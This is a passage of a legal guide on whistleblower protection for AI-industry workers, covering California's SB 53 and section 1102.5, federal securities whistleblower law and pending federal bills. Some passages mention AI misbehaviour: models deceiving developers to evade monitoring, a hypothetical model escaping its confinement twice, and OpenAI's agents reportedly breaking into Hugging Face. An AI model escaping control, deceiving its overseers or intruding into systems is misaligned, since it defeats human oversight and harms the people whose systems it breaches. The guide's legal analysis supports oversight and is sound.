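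The charter was public, but former employees could describe how OpenAI had used it in recruiting. They said that some people had turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit would keep OpenAI honest. Todor Markov, one of the twelve, said in an additional declaration that he had come to believe that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about his knowledge of the exit agreements, and that the charter had been a "smoke screen".

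Goldman (2025) reports in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. The company said that its nonprofit would remain and that it was adopting the same structure as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". Markov worked at Anthropic, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. This makes it harder to dismiss him as a competitor's employee, though it doesn't establish what Altman knew.

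### Why the judge refused it

On 1 May 2025, the judge refused permission to file the brief. Gonzalez Rogers (2025) explained in a footnote to *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* that the brief contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues".

The judge was deciding whether to dismiss Musk's claims. At that stage, a judge generally assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim, so further evidence makes little difference. The former employees' first-hand knowledge, which was their most valuable contribution, was therefore of little use to her.

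Encode, an advocacy group, had more success than the former employees with its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024). It applied while the judge was considering whether to block the restructuring temporarily, a decision in which courts do consider facts and the public interest. She accepted its brief but declined to block the restructuring in March 2025. In a forum discussion, *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, one commenter argued that Encode had offered a perspective that neither side represented, while the former employees were trying to introduce evidence without testifying. The original poster replied that both briefs made much the same case for nonprofit control. Both points have merit, but the timing alone could explain the different results.

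The commenter also pointed out that Musk could call former employees as witnesses. In May 2026 his lawyers called Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve, who had worked on AI safety. According to Piedmont Exedra, she told the jury that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products, and that it had dissolved her team in 2024. She said OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without that kind of work. Under cross-examination she acknowledged that commercial AI products needed enormous computing power, but said the mission did not necessarily need it. Courts have good reason to prefer witnesses to briefs on disputed facts, because witnesses can be cross-examined.

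On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported that Musk announced he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. No court has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI broke its promises about the nonprofit, and the former employees' own rights were never at issue in the case.

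### What the representation achieved

Press coverage did more than Lessig to bring about OpenAI's first concessions on equity. Within a week of Vox's story, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their units. Lessig became involved only after the story, and Kokotajlo wrote in June that the company had "only course-corrected under public pressure". Lessig may have influenced OpenAI's letters, but nobody has published evidence that he did.

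He had also talked about suing OpenAI, but AIWI's history of the case includes no such lawsuit. It does include the July 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The whistleblowers behind that complaint were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether any were his clients.

His clients had a lawyer who could compare their situations, which was valuable because the exit agreements had forbidden people to discuss their terms with one another but allowed them to consult a lawyer. A lawyer with 15 clients can see whether a threat is standard wording or aimed at one person, although he needs a client's permission to share what he learns. Joint clients also raise questions of professional ethics, which are discussed later with funding. Some of his clients later spoke publicly. Saunders, for example, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that AI workers needed stronger whistleblower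 protections. It is impossible to know whether he would have done so without free legal help.

The letter had some influence on policy. AIWI notes that the expert report behind California's SB 53 refers to the signatories' demands. But legislators did not get the idea of whistleblower provisions from the letter alone, since an earlier California bill, SB 1047, already had them.

The effort to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control is harder to assess. On 23 April 2025, while the judge was still considering the brief, more than 30 people sent an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval OpenAI needed. The signatories included Lessig and five of his twelve clients (Goldman 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and said it had talked to both attorneys general.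 The former employees had asked for this, but so had many others, and a separate coalition of California nonprofits and labour groups had petitioned the state two weeks before the open letter. The attorneys general could stop the restructuring, so the letter was probably more likely to affect the outcome than the rejected brief.

### Objections to the free help

In May 2024, when someone posted the *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, one commenter asked why current and former employees needed free help, arguing that they could afford lawyers and that firms that represent employees had probably already contacted them. Another commenter guessed that an opinion from a California employment lawyer would cost a few thousand dollars, which most OpenAI engineers could surely pay.

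The reply was that the public would also benefit, because more former employees might speak out if a lawyer showed that the agreements were unenforceable. These might include people who had signed but would never pay to question a contract because they wanted to avoid trouble.

This is a good reply, and there is also a practical one. A lawsuit costs much more than a lawyer's opinion, and the exit release would have made the loser pay the winner's legal fees. Much of a former employee's wealth could be in units that she could sell only with OpenAI's help. Many employment lawyers work for a contingency fee, a share of any money the client recovers, so they may earn nothing from a client who only wants permission to speak. Still, the objection is right that wealth matters, and a donor with a limited budget would probably do more good by paying for a contractor's lawyer than for a senior researcher's.

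Others objected to Lessig himself. In 2016 he had encouraged presidential electors to vote against Donald Trump despite their pledges, and offered them free legal support. One critic called this an attempt to steal an election and thought it should discourage people from working with him. Lessig has said he wanted the courts to settle an open constitutional question before it caused a crisis, and he accepted the ruling when he lost. Another commenter neither agreed nor disagreed with the critic, but thought the effort suggested some political motivation because it came after the election and focused on Trump's electors.

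A client may reasonably worry that people will judge her warning by her lawyer's politics. Lessig's politics seem to have done limited damage in this case. Volokh, who helped with the brief, writes for a blog that calls itself "often libertarian", and a Republican senator, Chuck Grassley, introduced the federal AI whistleblower bill in 2025. Musk was at least as divisive as Lessig, and Markov felt he had to say publicly that the brief had "nothing to do with Elon Musk".

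A famous lawyer can get an article published or a journalist to call back, which helped people who wanted to change company policy. A lawyer unknown to journalists may be better for someone like Ines, who wants to make a confidential report and keep her job.

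## What California law protects: the general statute and SB 53

Two California statutes settle most questions about whether an AI company may punish an employee for giving a warning. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report lawbreaking. SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, and it protects some of their employees who report certain dangers, even if no law has been broken. It also turned some of the developers' safety promises into legal duties, and any employee may report a breach of those duties.

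### The general statute

Section 1102.5 protects employees regardless of job title or seniority. CSUDH's workplace notice, *Whistleblower Protection Act*, defines an employee as anyone employed by a private or public employer.

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. She can be wrong and still be protected, as long as the facts she knew made her belief reasonable, not just sincere.

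She may tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to deal with the violation. Under the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, she may also give information to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

Some less obvious parts of the section matter a great deal to AI workers. It protects employees even when reporting problems is part of their job, so a company can't argue that a safety tester who wrote up a violation was only doing her job. It also protects an employee whose employer believes she has reported a violation or may report one, so a company that looks for the source of a tip and fires the wrong engineer has still broken the law. An employee may refuse to take part in an illegal activity. A new employer may not punish her for having reported her previous one, which is useful in an industry where a few companies hire from each other.

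The section does not apply to an employer's action against someone who violates the confidentiality of "trade secret information". A developer could call almost any unpublished test result a trade secret and say that it fired an employee for revealing it. Accepting that argument in full would leave little of the section's protection, so courts may well read the exception narrowly, but a lawyer can't count on it. The cautious course is to describe the violation with no more technical detail than the agency needs. Federal trade-secret immunity may protect the employee from a lawsuit over the secret, but it doesn't stop the company from firing her.

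### Who is a covered employee

SB 53's whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. They protect covered employees, who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies out a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) without permission, and this results in death, bodily injury or damage to property.
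- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The list determines who is a covered employee but does not limit what she may report. She is covered if her job involves the risk of one of these incidents, even if none has happened.

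LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but it expects disputes over who qualifies. A broad reading would include anyone in information security, because a theft of model weights could lead to a loss of property, while a narrow reading would include only staff who deal with catastrophic risks.

An employee can draw two arguments for the broad reading from the text. First, SB 53 separately defines critical safety incident for the reports that companies must file with the state, and that definition counts a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. The Labor Code's definition also counts property damage, so it covers much more security work. Second, the act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

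### Which dangers she may report

A covered employee may report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety. As under the general statute, she needs reasonable cause to believe this.

A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material. The feared harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

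- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form, unless the only other source is another foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

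LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person falls outside the definition, however large it is. In the invented waterworks example, the model Ines tests helps a human attacker, so her finding probably doesn't qualify unless the attack would amount to releasing something like a chemical weapon. Her employer may not be a frontier developer either, so she was right to look for a broken law.

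Under the chapter, the dangerous model can be any foundation model that a frontier developer builds or uses, including a small one that is not a frontier model.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Under the general statute, that colleague can be any employee with such authority. A human resources manager may have no authority over her and no responsibility for safety incidents, so she would do better to tell her own manager as well.

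The chapter contains no trade-secret exception like the one in section 1102.5, but SB 53 does protect secrets after a report arrives. Covered employees' reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, and the attorney general must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing a report to the legislature, the governor or other agencies.

### Notices and the anonymous channel

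Frontier developers must tell covered employees about these rights. They can either display a notice in every workplace at all times and give new and remote staff an equivalent one, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and get their acknowledgment.

A company that sends individual notices has to decide which employees it considers covered. A client who received a notice therefore has useful evidence if the company later argues that her job didn't qualify. Not receiving a notice proves much less, because the company may have read the definition too narrowly.

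Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a "reasonable" internal process for anonymously reporting catastrophic danger and violations of SB 53's transparency rules. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and the company's response with its officers and directors, except those accused in that report.

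The quarterly report makes it harder for a board to say that nobody told it about a danger. But a company can finish testing a model and release it within a quarter, so the directors may not see an employee's urgent concern until after the release.

LawAI warns that companies will often be able to work out who made an anonymous report, especially if only a few people may use the channel. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no protection under the chapter. Her lawyer should check the evidence before she uses the channel, even though the report is anonymous.

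### When a broken safety promise breaks the law

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety policy could say that it had broken no law. A large frontier developer that departs from its framework now violates SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the violation to a government agency.

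SB 53 created other duties that employees can report on in the same way:

- Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Large ones must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.
- They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
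- They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large ones also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

SB 53 states that employees who are not covered keep their right to report such violations under section 1102.5. But they don't get the right to report a catastrophic danger when the developer has broken no rule.

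The statute protects employees who disclose a safety failure only if the failure involves a violation or a catastrophic danger, and in the second case only if the employee is covered. Lawyers can easily miss these limits. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for California lawyers, describes the protection more broadly, listing "disclosing internal safety failures" and raising concerns about inadequate security among the activities protected from retaliation.

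ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The value of a tip also depends on how specific the framework is, and the company writes it itself, because a promise to "take appropriate measures" is very hard to break. The company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a lawyer has to find the version that applied on the day of the alleged violation.

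### Three clients at one company

Suppose a large frontier developer uses a new model to run some of its own computer systems. The model has twice escaped the environment meant to confine it, but nobody was hurt. The company promises in its framework to monitor models constantly during internal use, and it says on its website that it kept this promise. In fact, a manager had switched off the monitoring for three weeks to save money.

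Priya is a security engineer who protects the model's weights, so she has a good argument that she is a covered employee. She fears that the model will escape again, get into a hospital group's network and cause about 40 deaths.

Forty deaths alone do not meet the threshold, but the definition also counts serious injuries, so Priya's lawyer should ask how many she would expect. If she has good reason to expect 11 serious injuries in addition to the deaths, the total is 51 and the danger qualifies. It would also qualify if property damage could exceed $1 billion. The lawyer must not push her towards a convenient number, because the company will ask how she arrived at it.

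If Priya's honest estimate stays at 40 deaths and a few injuries, she won't be protected for reporting the danger alone. She can still report the monitoring lapse and the false statement, which both appear to violate SB 53, and describe the escapes to explain why the lapse matters. As a covered employee, she can rely on both statutes, and a report under SB 53 avoids the trade-secret exception.

Dana, a product manager who plans launch dates, learned about the lapse from a budget memo. Her job has nothing to do with critical safety incidents, so SB 53 probably doesn't cover her. If she wrote to the attorney general only to say that the model was dangerous, SB 53 wouldn't protect her even if she feared 4,000 deaths. Her letter should be about the broken promise and the false statement, which section 1102.5 lets her report.

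The company might reply that whoever wrote the statement honestly believed it. Evidence that this person had also received the memo would help Dana. Even without that evidence, she needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, and the good-faith exemption covers the false statement but not the failure to follow the framework.

Marcus works on contract as a red-teamer, someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses. His lawyer should first ask who pays his wages. If he is self-employed, neither statute is likely to protect him unless a court decides he is really an employee. He can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which must give the public a way to do so. But the office doesn't have to review his report, and SB 53 doesn't stop the developer from ending his contract. Since nobody was hurt, the escapes may not count as critical safety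 incidents unless the model deceived the company in order to escape.

Marcus is better off if a staffing firm employs him and sends him to the developer. Section 1102.5 applies to "client employers", which are roughly businesses that use a labour contractor's workers for part of their usual work. He could argue that neither the firm nor the developer may punish him for reporting the false statement. LawAI's general warning that California law leaves out contractors is right for freelancers but may understate his protection. He would still have trouble claiming SB 53's right to report a danger, because the legislature deliberately removed contractors from that part of the bill.

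### How contractors lost their protection

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, proposed broader protection in 2024. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have protected contractors' workers as well as developers' own staff. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that this was one reason Daniel Kokotajlo supported it. Employees could have reported an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, according to LegiPlex's summary of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

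SB 53 also began with broader protection. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the July 2025 version covered employees and contractors, whatever their responsibilities, as well as outside firms that helped a developer assess catastrophic risk and those firms' employees. The harm threshold was higher, at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the harm could come from a "course of conduct" as well as a single incident. The definition also included models that assist in a cyberattack. Ines's waterworks finding could have qualified if enough people were at risk.

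Most of this was cut between 2 and 5 September, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation that compared the drafts. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns", and notes that red-teamers and auditors would have no protection as a result. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

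It isn't publicly known who asked for the change. Wiener told the Public Press that he couldn't recall the details, and his office said it couldn't name the people involved. His staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Anthropic publicly supported the bill, and its letter to the committee listed clear whistleblower protections among the bill's merits.

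Both supporters and opponents of SB 53 gave reasons for narrow protection. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protection unfairly. He said Encode also took seriously the companies' fear of losing trade secrets. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group argued that whistleblower protection should depend on whether the reported conduct is illegal, because employees and employers can both see where that line is. They wrote that researchers often disagree about what is risky and that a phrase such as "specific and substantial danger" is subjective.

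The business groups' concern about uncertainty is reasonable, but their claim that existing law covered AI safety is true only when someone has broken a law or made a workplace unsafe. They cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health, although that act is mainly about fraud.

Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to leave out contractors. SB 53 protects reports to the government and to people inside the company, not to competitors or the press. A red-teamer who writes confidentially to the attorney general reveals no more than an employee who does the same. The change to drop contractors did leave companies with fewer potential whistleblowers, but some of the people it excluded are those companies hire to find dangers.

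### Testing the criticisms against the text

Some criticisms of SB 53 rest on a misreading. The Public Press reported that the law protects employees only after harm occurs, unless they predict a catastrophe. Its comparison table goes further and lists reports made before harm as "not protected". Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, similarly objected that employees shouldn't have to wait for a concern to result in a death or another "dramatic" event before they may report it.

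Both mistook the list of critical safety incidents, which only helps define who is covered, for a list of what employees may report. A catastrophic risk is by definition something that may happen, so a covered employee can report one before anyone is hurt. Any employee can report a violation of SB 53, such as a false safety statement, even if nobody is ever hurt. When the Public Press asked Wiener whether the law protected people who speak up before the harm, he correctly answered that protection would apply "before or after".

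Luskin, a researcher at Princeton University, also wrote that whistleblowers would have to show that a risk was foreseeable and material. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, told the Public Press that an employee would need a crystal ball. These criticisms overstate the burden, because an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger. But the law may look that way to a frightened employee. Luskin expects companies to fight over each qualifying phrase, which would make lawsuits slow and expensive.

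The threshold itself is harder to defend. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would be too small to report, while New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person. A high threshold makes sense for deciding which companies must write frameworks and file reports, since those duties cost money, but it makes less sense for a confidential letter to the attorney general, who can ignore a weak one. Nobody can reliably tell a risk of 40 deaths from a risk of 60 with a new kind of technology, so a cautious employee may say nothing.

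LawAI's objection to the "single incident" rule is also sound, because a model could kill hundreds of people in separate accidents over a year without any single accident reaching the threshold.

Section 1102.5 forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee because a relative made a report protected by that section. If Priya's husband works for the same developer and she reports its false statement, the company may not punish him for it. LawAI writes that the protections don't extend to family members, which could discourage people in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. But that is true only when the report is about a danger alone.

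LawAI also says that the outside reporting channels have no confidentiality requirement. However, SB 53 lets covered employees use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly committee's summary of existing law, officials must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review. This requirement doesn't cover the whole investigation, so a lawyer should ask what happens after that review.

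Luskin was unsure whether "the Attorney General" meant California's or the federal one. This hardly matters, because the federal attorney general is a "federal authority" and so also a permitted recipient. She raised a more serious problem with the exclusion for lawful federal activity, pointing out that atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still hurt people. The Public Press noted that the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. If a developer built an unsafe model for the military, it might argue that the danger came from the government's lawful use. The employee could answer that it came from the developer's own work, and the text doesn't settle which view is right.

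Employees whom neither statute covers may still have a claim for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. This claim is less predictable than the statutory ones, but Luskin considers it a significant right.

### The law in its first year

SB 53 doesn't require the state to publish a list of the companies it covers. Using public information, LawAI counted two frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classified only OpenAI as large. The true number is almost certainly higher now. Developers don't always disclose how much computing power they used, and the total includes later fine-tuning as well as original training. Anthropic's letter of support described the company as one of the developers the bill would govern. The revenue test includes affiliated companies, so Alphabet's revenue puts Google DeepMind well above the $500 million threshold, and it would count as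 a large frontier developer if its models meet the computing threshold.

When it isn't obvious whether SB 53 covers a client's employer, the lawyer should ask whether the company has published a frontier AI framework or given staff the required notice. Either would be a strong sign that the company believes the law applies to it.

The definitions may soon change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, includes which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make well.

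SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish how their anonymous reporting channels work, so outsiders can see little of them. OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns in the month the law took effect. Its legal team runs its channels, and LawAI warns that putting in-house lawyers in charge of a channel could deter people from using it. The law requires only that the process be "reasonable," a term it doesn't define.

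Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the protections look inadequate as written but that the state could improve them by how it interprets the law. For example, the attorney general could announce a broad reading of "covered employee". Courts wouldn't have to follow it, but it would reassure people who are deciding whether to call.

The state also needs staff who can understand the reports it receives, which LawAI considers the next priority. LawAI adds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger when nobody has broken the law. Even if Priya does everything right, the office may only be able to pass on her warning.

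SB 53 also did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Wiener called that a mistake. The gap exists partly because most critical safety incidents, as the law defines them, require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. To be protected by SB 53, an employee who had warned about the agents beforehand would have needed reasonable cause to fear something much worse than what happened, or evidence that OpenAI was breaking one of its duties.

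In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), but that phrase doesn't commit OpenAI to supporting wider whistleblower protection.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the break-in and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 15 November. The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.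 The suit also calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The state still has to prove these allegations.

The lawsuit is about OpenAI's models and public statements, not about how it treated a whistleblower. It still matters to someone like Dana because it suggests that the office will act on evidence that a developer has misled people about safety.

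As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a decision on SB 53's whistleblower chapter. NPR reported that the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October dispute the company's reasons. If they sue under SB 53, a court might have to decide who counts as a covered employee and whether they took their concerns to a permitted recipient.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its framework, makes a false safety statement or fails to file a required report. These penalties don't cover retaliation, so an employee who suffers it will usually have to bring her own claim. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, SB 53 puts a heavy burden of proof on the company.

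The public doesn't know how many covered employees have used SB 53, because their reports are confidential and the attorney general's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. Federal law could override the statute before courts have had much chance to interpret it.

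## Federal protection: securities law now and the bills before Congress

Federal law gives AI workers no general right to warn about a dangerous model, but it protects people who report that a company has misled its investors. Developers make promises about safety while raising large sums of money. If one of those promises is false, an employee who knows it may have a securities case even if the model breaks no law.

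### Turning a safety concern into a securities matter

The main federal rule against securities fraud, SEC Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. It also forbids half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule also applies to private companies, so it covers their funding rounds and tender offers. In April 2025 federal authorities accused the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that people were completing by hand.

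Silence alone usually isn't securities fraud. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), which bans misleading statements. A developer that tells investors nothing about a frightening test result may therefore have committed no fraud. The lawyer has to find something the company said and compare it with what the client knows.

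Dana, the product manager in an earlier invented example, knows of a lapse in the monitoring that her company claims is constant. Suppose the company repeated that claim in a presentation to investors. Dana's lawyer would check that the presentation came after the lapse and then ask why investors would care. A $1 million fine under SB 53 would hardly matter to a large developer. But the company's new model had twice escaped its test environment, and investors might well care if the escapes could drive away major customers or lead to a lawsuit like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

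Vague statements such as "we take safety seriously" rarely support a fraud claim. A risk warning can support one if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders pursue such a claim against Alphabet, which had not told them about a flaw that exposed Google+ users' data.

The client's report should mention investors from the start. An employee who complains only that a model is dangerous, and first brings up shareholders after the company fires her, will struggle to show that it punished her for reporting fraud. Her lawyer can help with the wording, but she must actually believe, on reasonable grounds, that the company misled investors.

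### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. Both laws forbid retaliation, but the differences between them can decide a case.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Companies with SEC-registered securities or a duty to file SEC reports, their consolidated subsidiaries, and their contractors | Listed and private companies |
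| Who must receive the report | A federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation |
| Deadline | 180 days to complain to the Labor Department | Generally six years to sue in federal court |
| Back pay | The full amount, with interest | Double, with interest |
| Forced arbitration | Barred | Allowed by several appeals courts |
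| Award for the tip | None | 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects, if sanctions exceed $1 million |

According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, Sarbanes-Oxley may protect employees of listed companies with AI products if they disclose securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a violation of an SEC rule. The Act also covers disclosures of mail, wire and bank fraud. An employee who reports that the company lied to a customer by email could therefore be protected, though judges have disagreed about whether the fraud must affect shareholders.

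The statute protects internal reports, which matters because most employees go to a manager first. The main risk is its short filing deadline. An employee who spends seven months negotiating with the company in the hope of getting her job back may lose her claim without realizing it. If she files in time and the Labor Department hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days, she can move the case to federal court.

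In Lawson v. FMR (2014), the Supreme Court extended the Act to employees of private firms that work for public companies. Marcus, the red-teamer in the earlier example, could rely on this ruling if a staffing firm employed him and the developer were a public company. Lower courts have often required the reported fraud to involve the public company, so a complaint about the staffing firm's own accounts probably wouldn't qualify.

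Dodd-Frank is more generous, but only to people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations. The company fired him before he had told the SEC, and he missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. In Digital Realty v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he wasn't a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank.

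If Dana tells her manager on Monday, is fired on Wednesday and writes to the SEC on Thursday, she is too late for a Dodd-Frank claim over the firing. If she writes to the SEC first, the Act can protect her even when the company fires her for what she told the manager. An employee of a private developer may be covered only by Dodd-Frank and not by Sarbanes-Oxley, so her lawyer has a strong reason to send the SEC report before she raises the matter inside the company.

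The SEC pays awards to people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case. Information an employee learned from the company's lawyers in a privileged interview generally doesn't count as original. The rules also limit when directors, officers and compliance staff can receive awards. Anyone seeking an award anonymously must submit the tip through a lawyer.

If Dana's tip led the SEC to impose a $50 million sanction and the company paid in full, her award would be between $5 million and $15 million. If the SEC collected only $20 million, the range would be $2 million to $6 million. If the sanction were $900,000 and no related sanctions brought the total above $1 million, she would get nothing. To set the amount within the range, the SEC considers how useful the information was and how much she helped, and it can pay less to someone who delayed unreasonably or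 took part in the fraud. Several whistleblowers in one case share a single award.

A whistleblower cannot count on receiving an SEC award. In its 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received almost 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and made awards to 47 individuals. A case can take years, and even a successful one deals with what the company told investors. The SEC can punish a false statement about a model, but it has no general power to stop the model's release.

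### What changes when a developer goes public

Anthropic's employees came under Sarbanes-Oxley when the company went public on 19 November 2026. As the Act is worded, it doesn't cover a company's employees when the company has only applied to list its shares. An Anthropic employee fired in early November for telling her manager about misleading statements would probably have had no claim under the Act, but one fired for the same reason in December could have one.

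Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has long been publicly listed, as have Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Alibaba also has shares registered in the United States. OpenAI appears to still be privately held. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, so its employees' protection depends on SpaceX's registration, which a lawyer can check in the SEC's public database. Where employees work also matters, because courts have generally refused to apply Sarbanes-Oxley to people who work abroad, and much of Google DeepMind's staff is in London.

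A listed company must also disclose much more, including its main risks, in a prospectus and then in regular reports. This gives a safety researcher more statements to compare with what she has seen. Leaving something out is also riskier, because people who bought shares under a registration statement can sue if it omitted a material fact that the law required it to include.

A stock exchange listing can weaken the company's hold over former staff. OpenAI could threaten to exclude people from tender offers because they had nowhere else to sell their shares. Once the shares are listed and the usual ban on early sales by insiders has expired, former employees can sell without the company's help. The company could still withhold equity that hasn't vested.

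An employee of a listed company who knows about an alarming, undisclosed test result could be committing insider trading if she sells her shares before the public learns of it, or if she passes the information to a friend who trades on it. Her lawyer should raise this in the first meeting, since a suspicious sale would give the company an easy way to attack her motives.

Listed companies' audit committees must offer staff a confidential, anonymous way to raise accounting and auditing concerns. That channel wasn't designed for concerns about model safety, so the committee may have no one who knows how to handle a researcher's complaint about model evaluations.

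### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced a bill that would directly protect warnings about danger. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the House version, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. Senator Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, argued that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators or the public do (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025).

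The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would protect employees who report an "AI violation". This can be any violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI considers the protection for reports of danger the bill's most important feature, because the employee doesn't have to identify a law that was broken.

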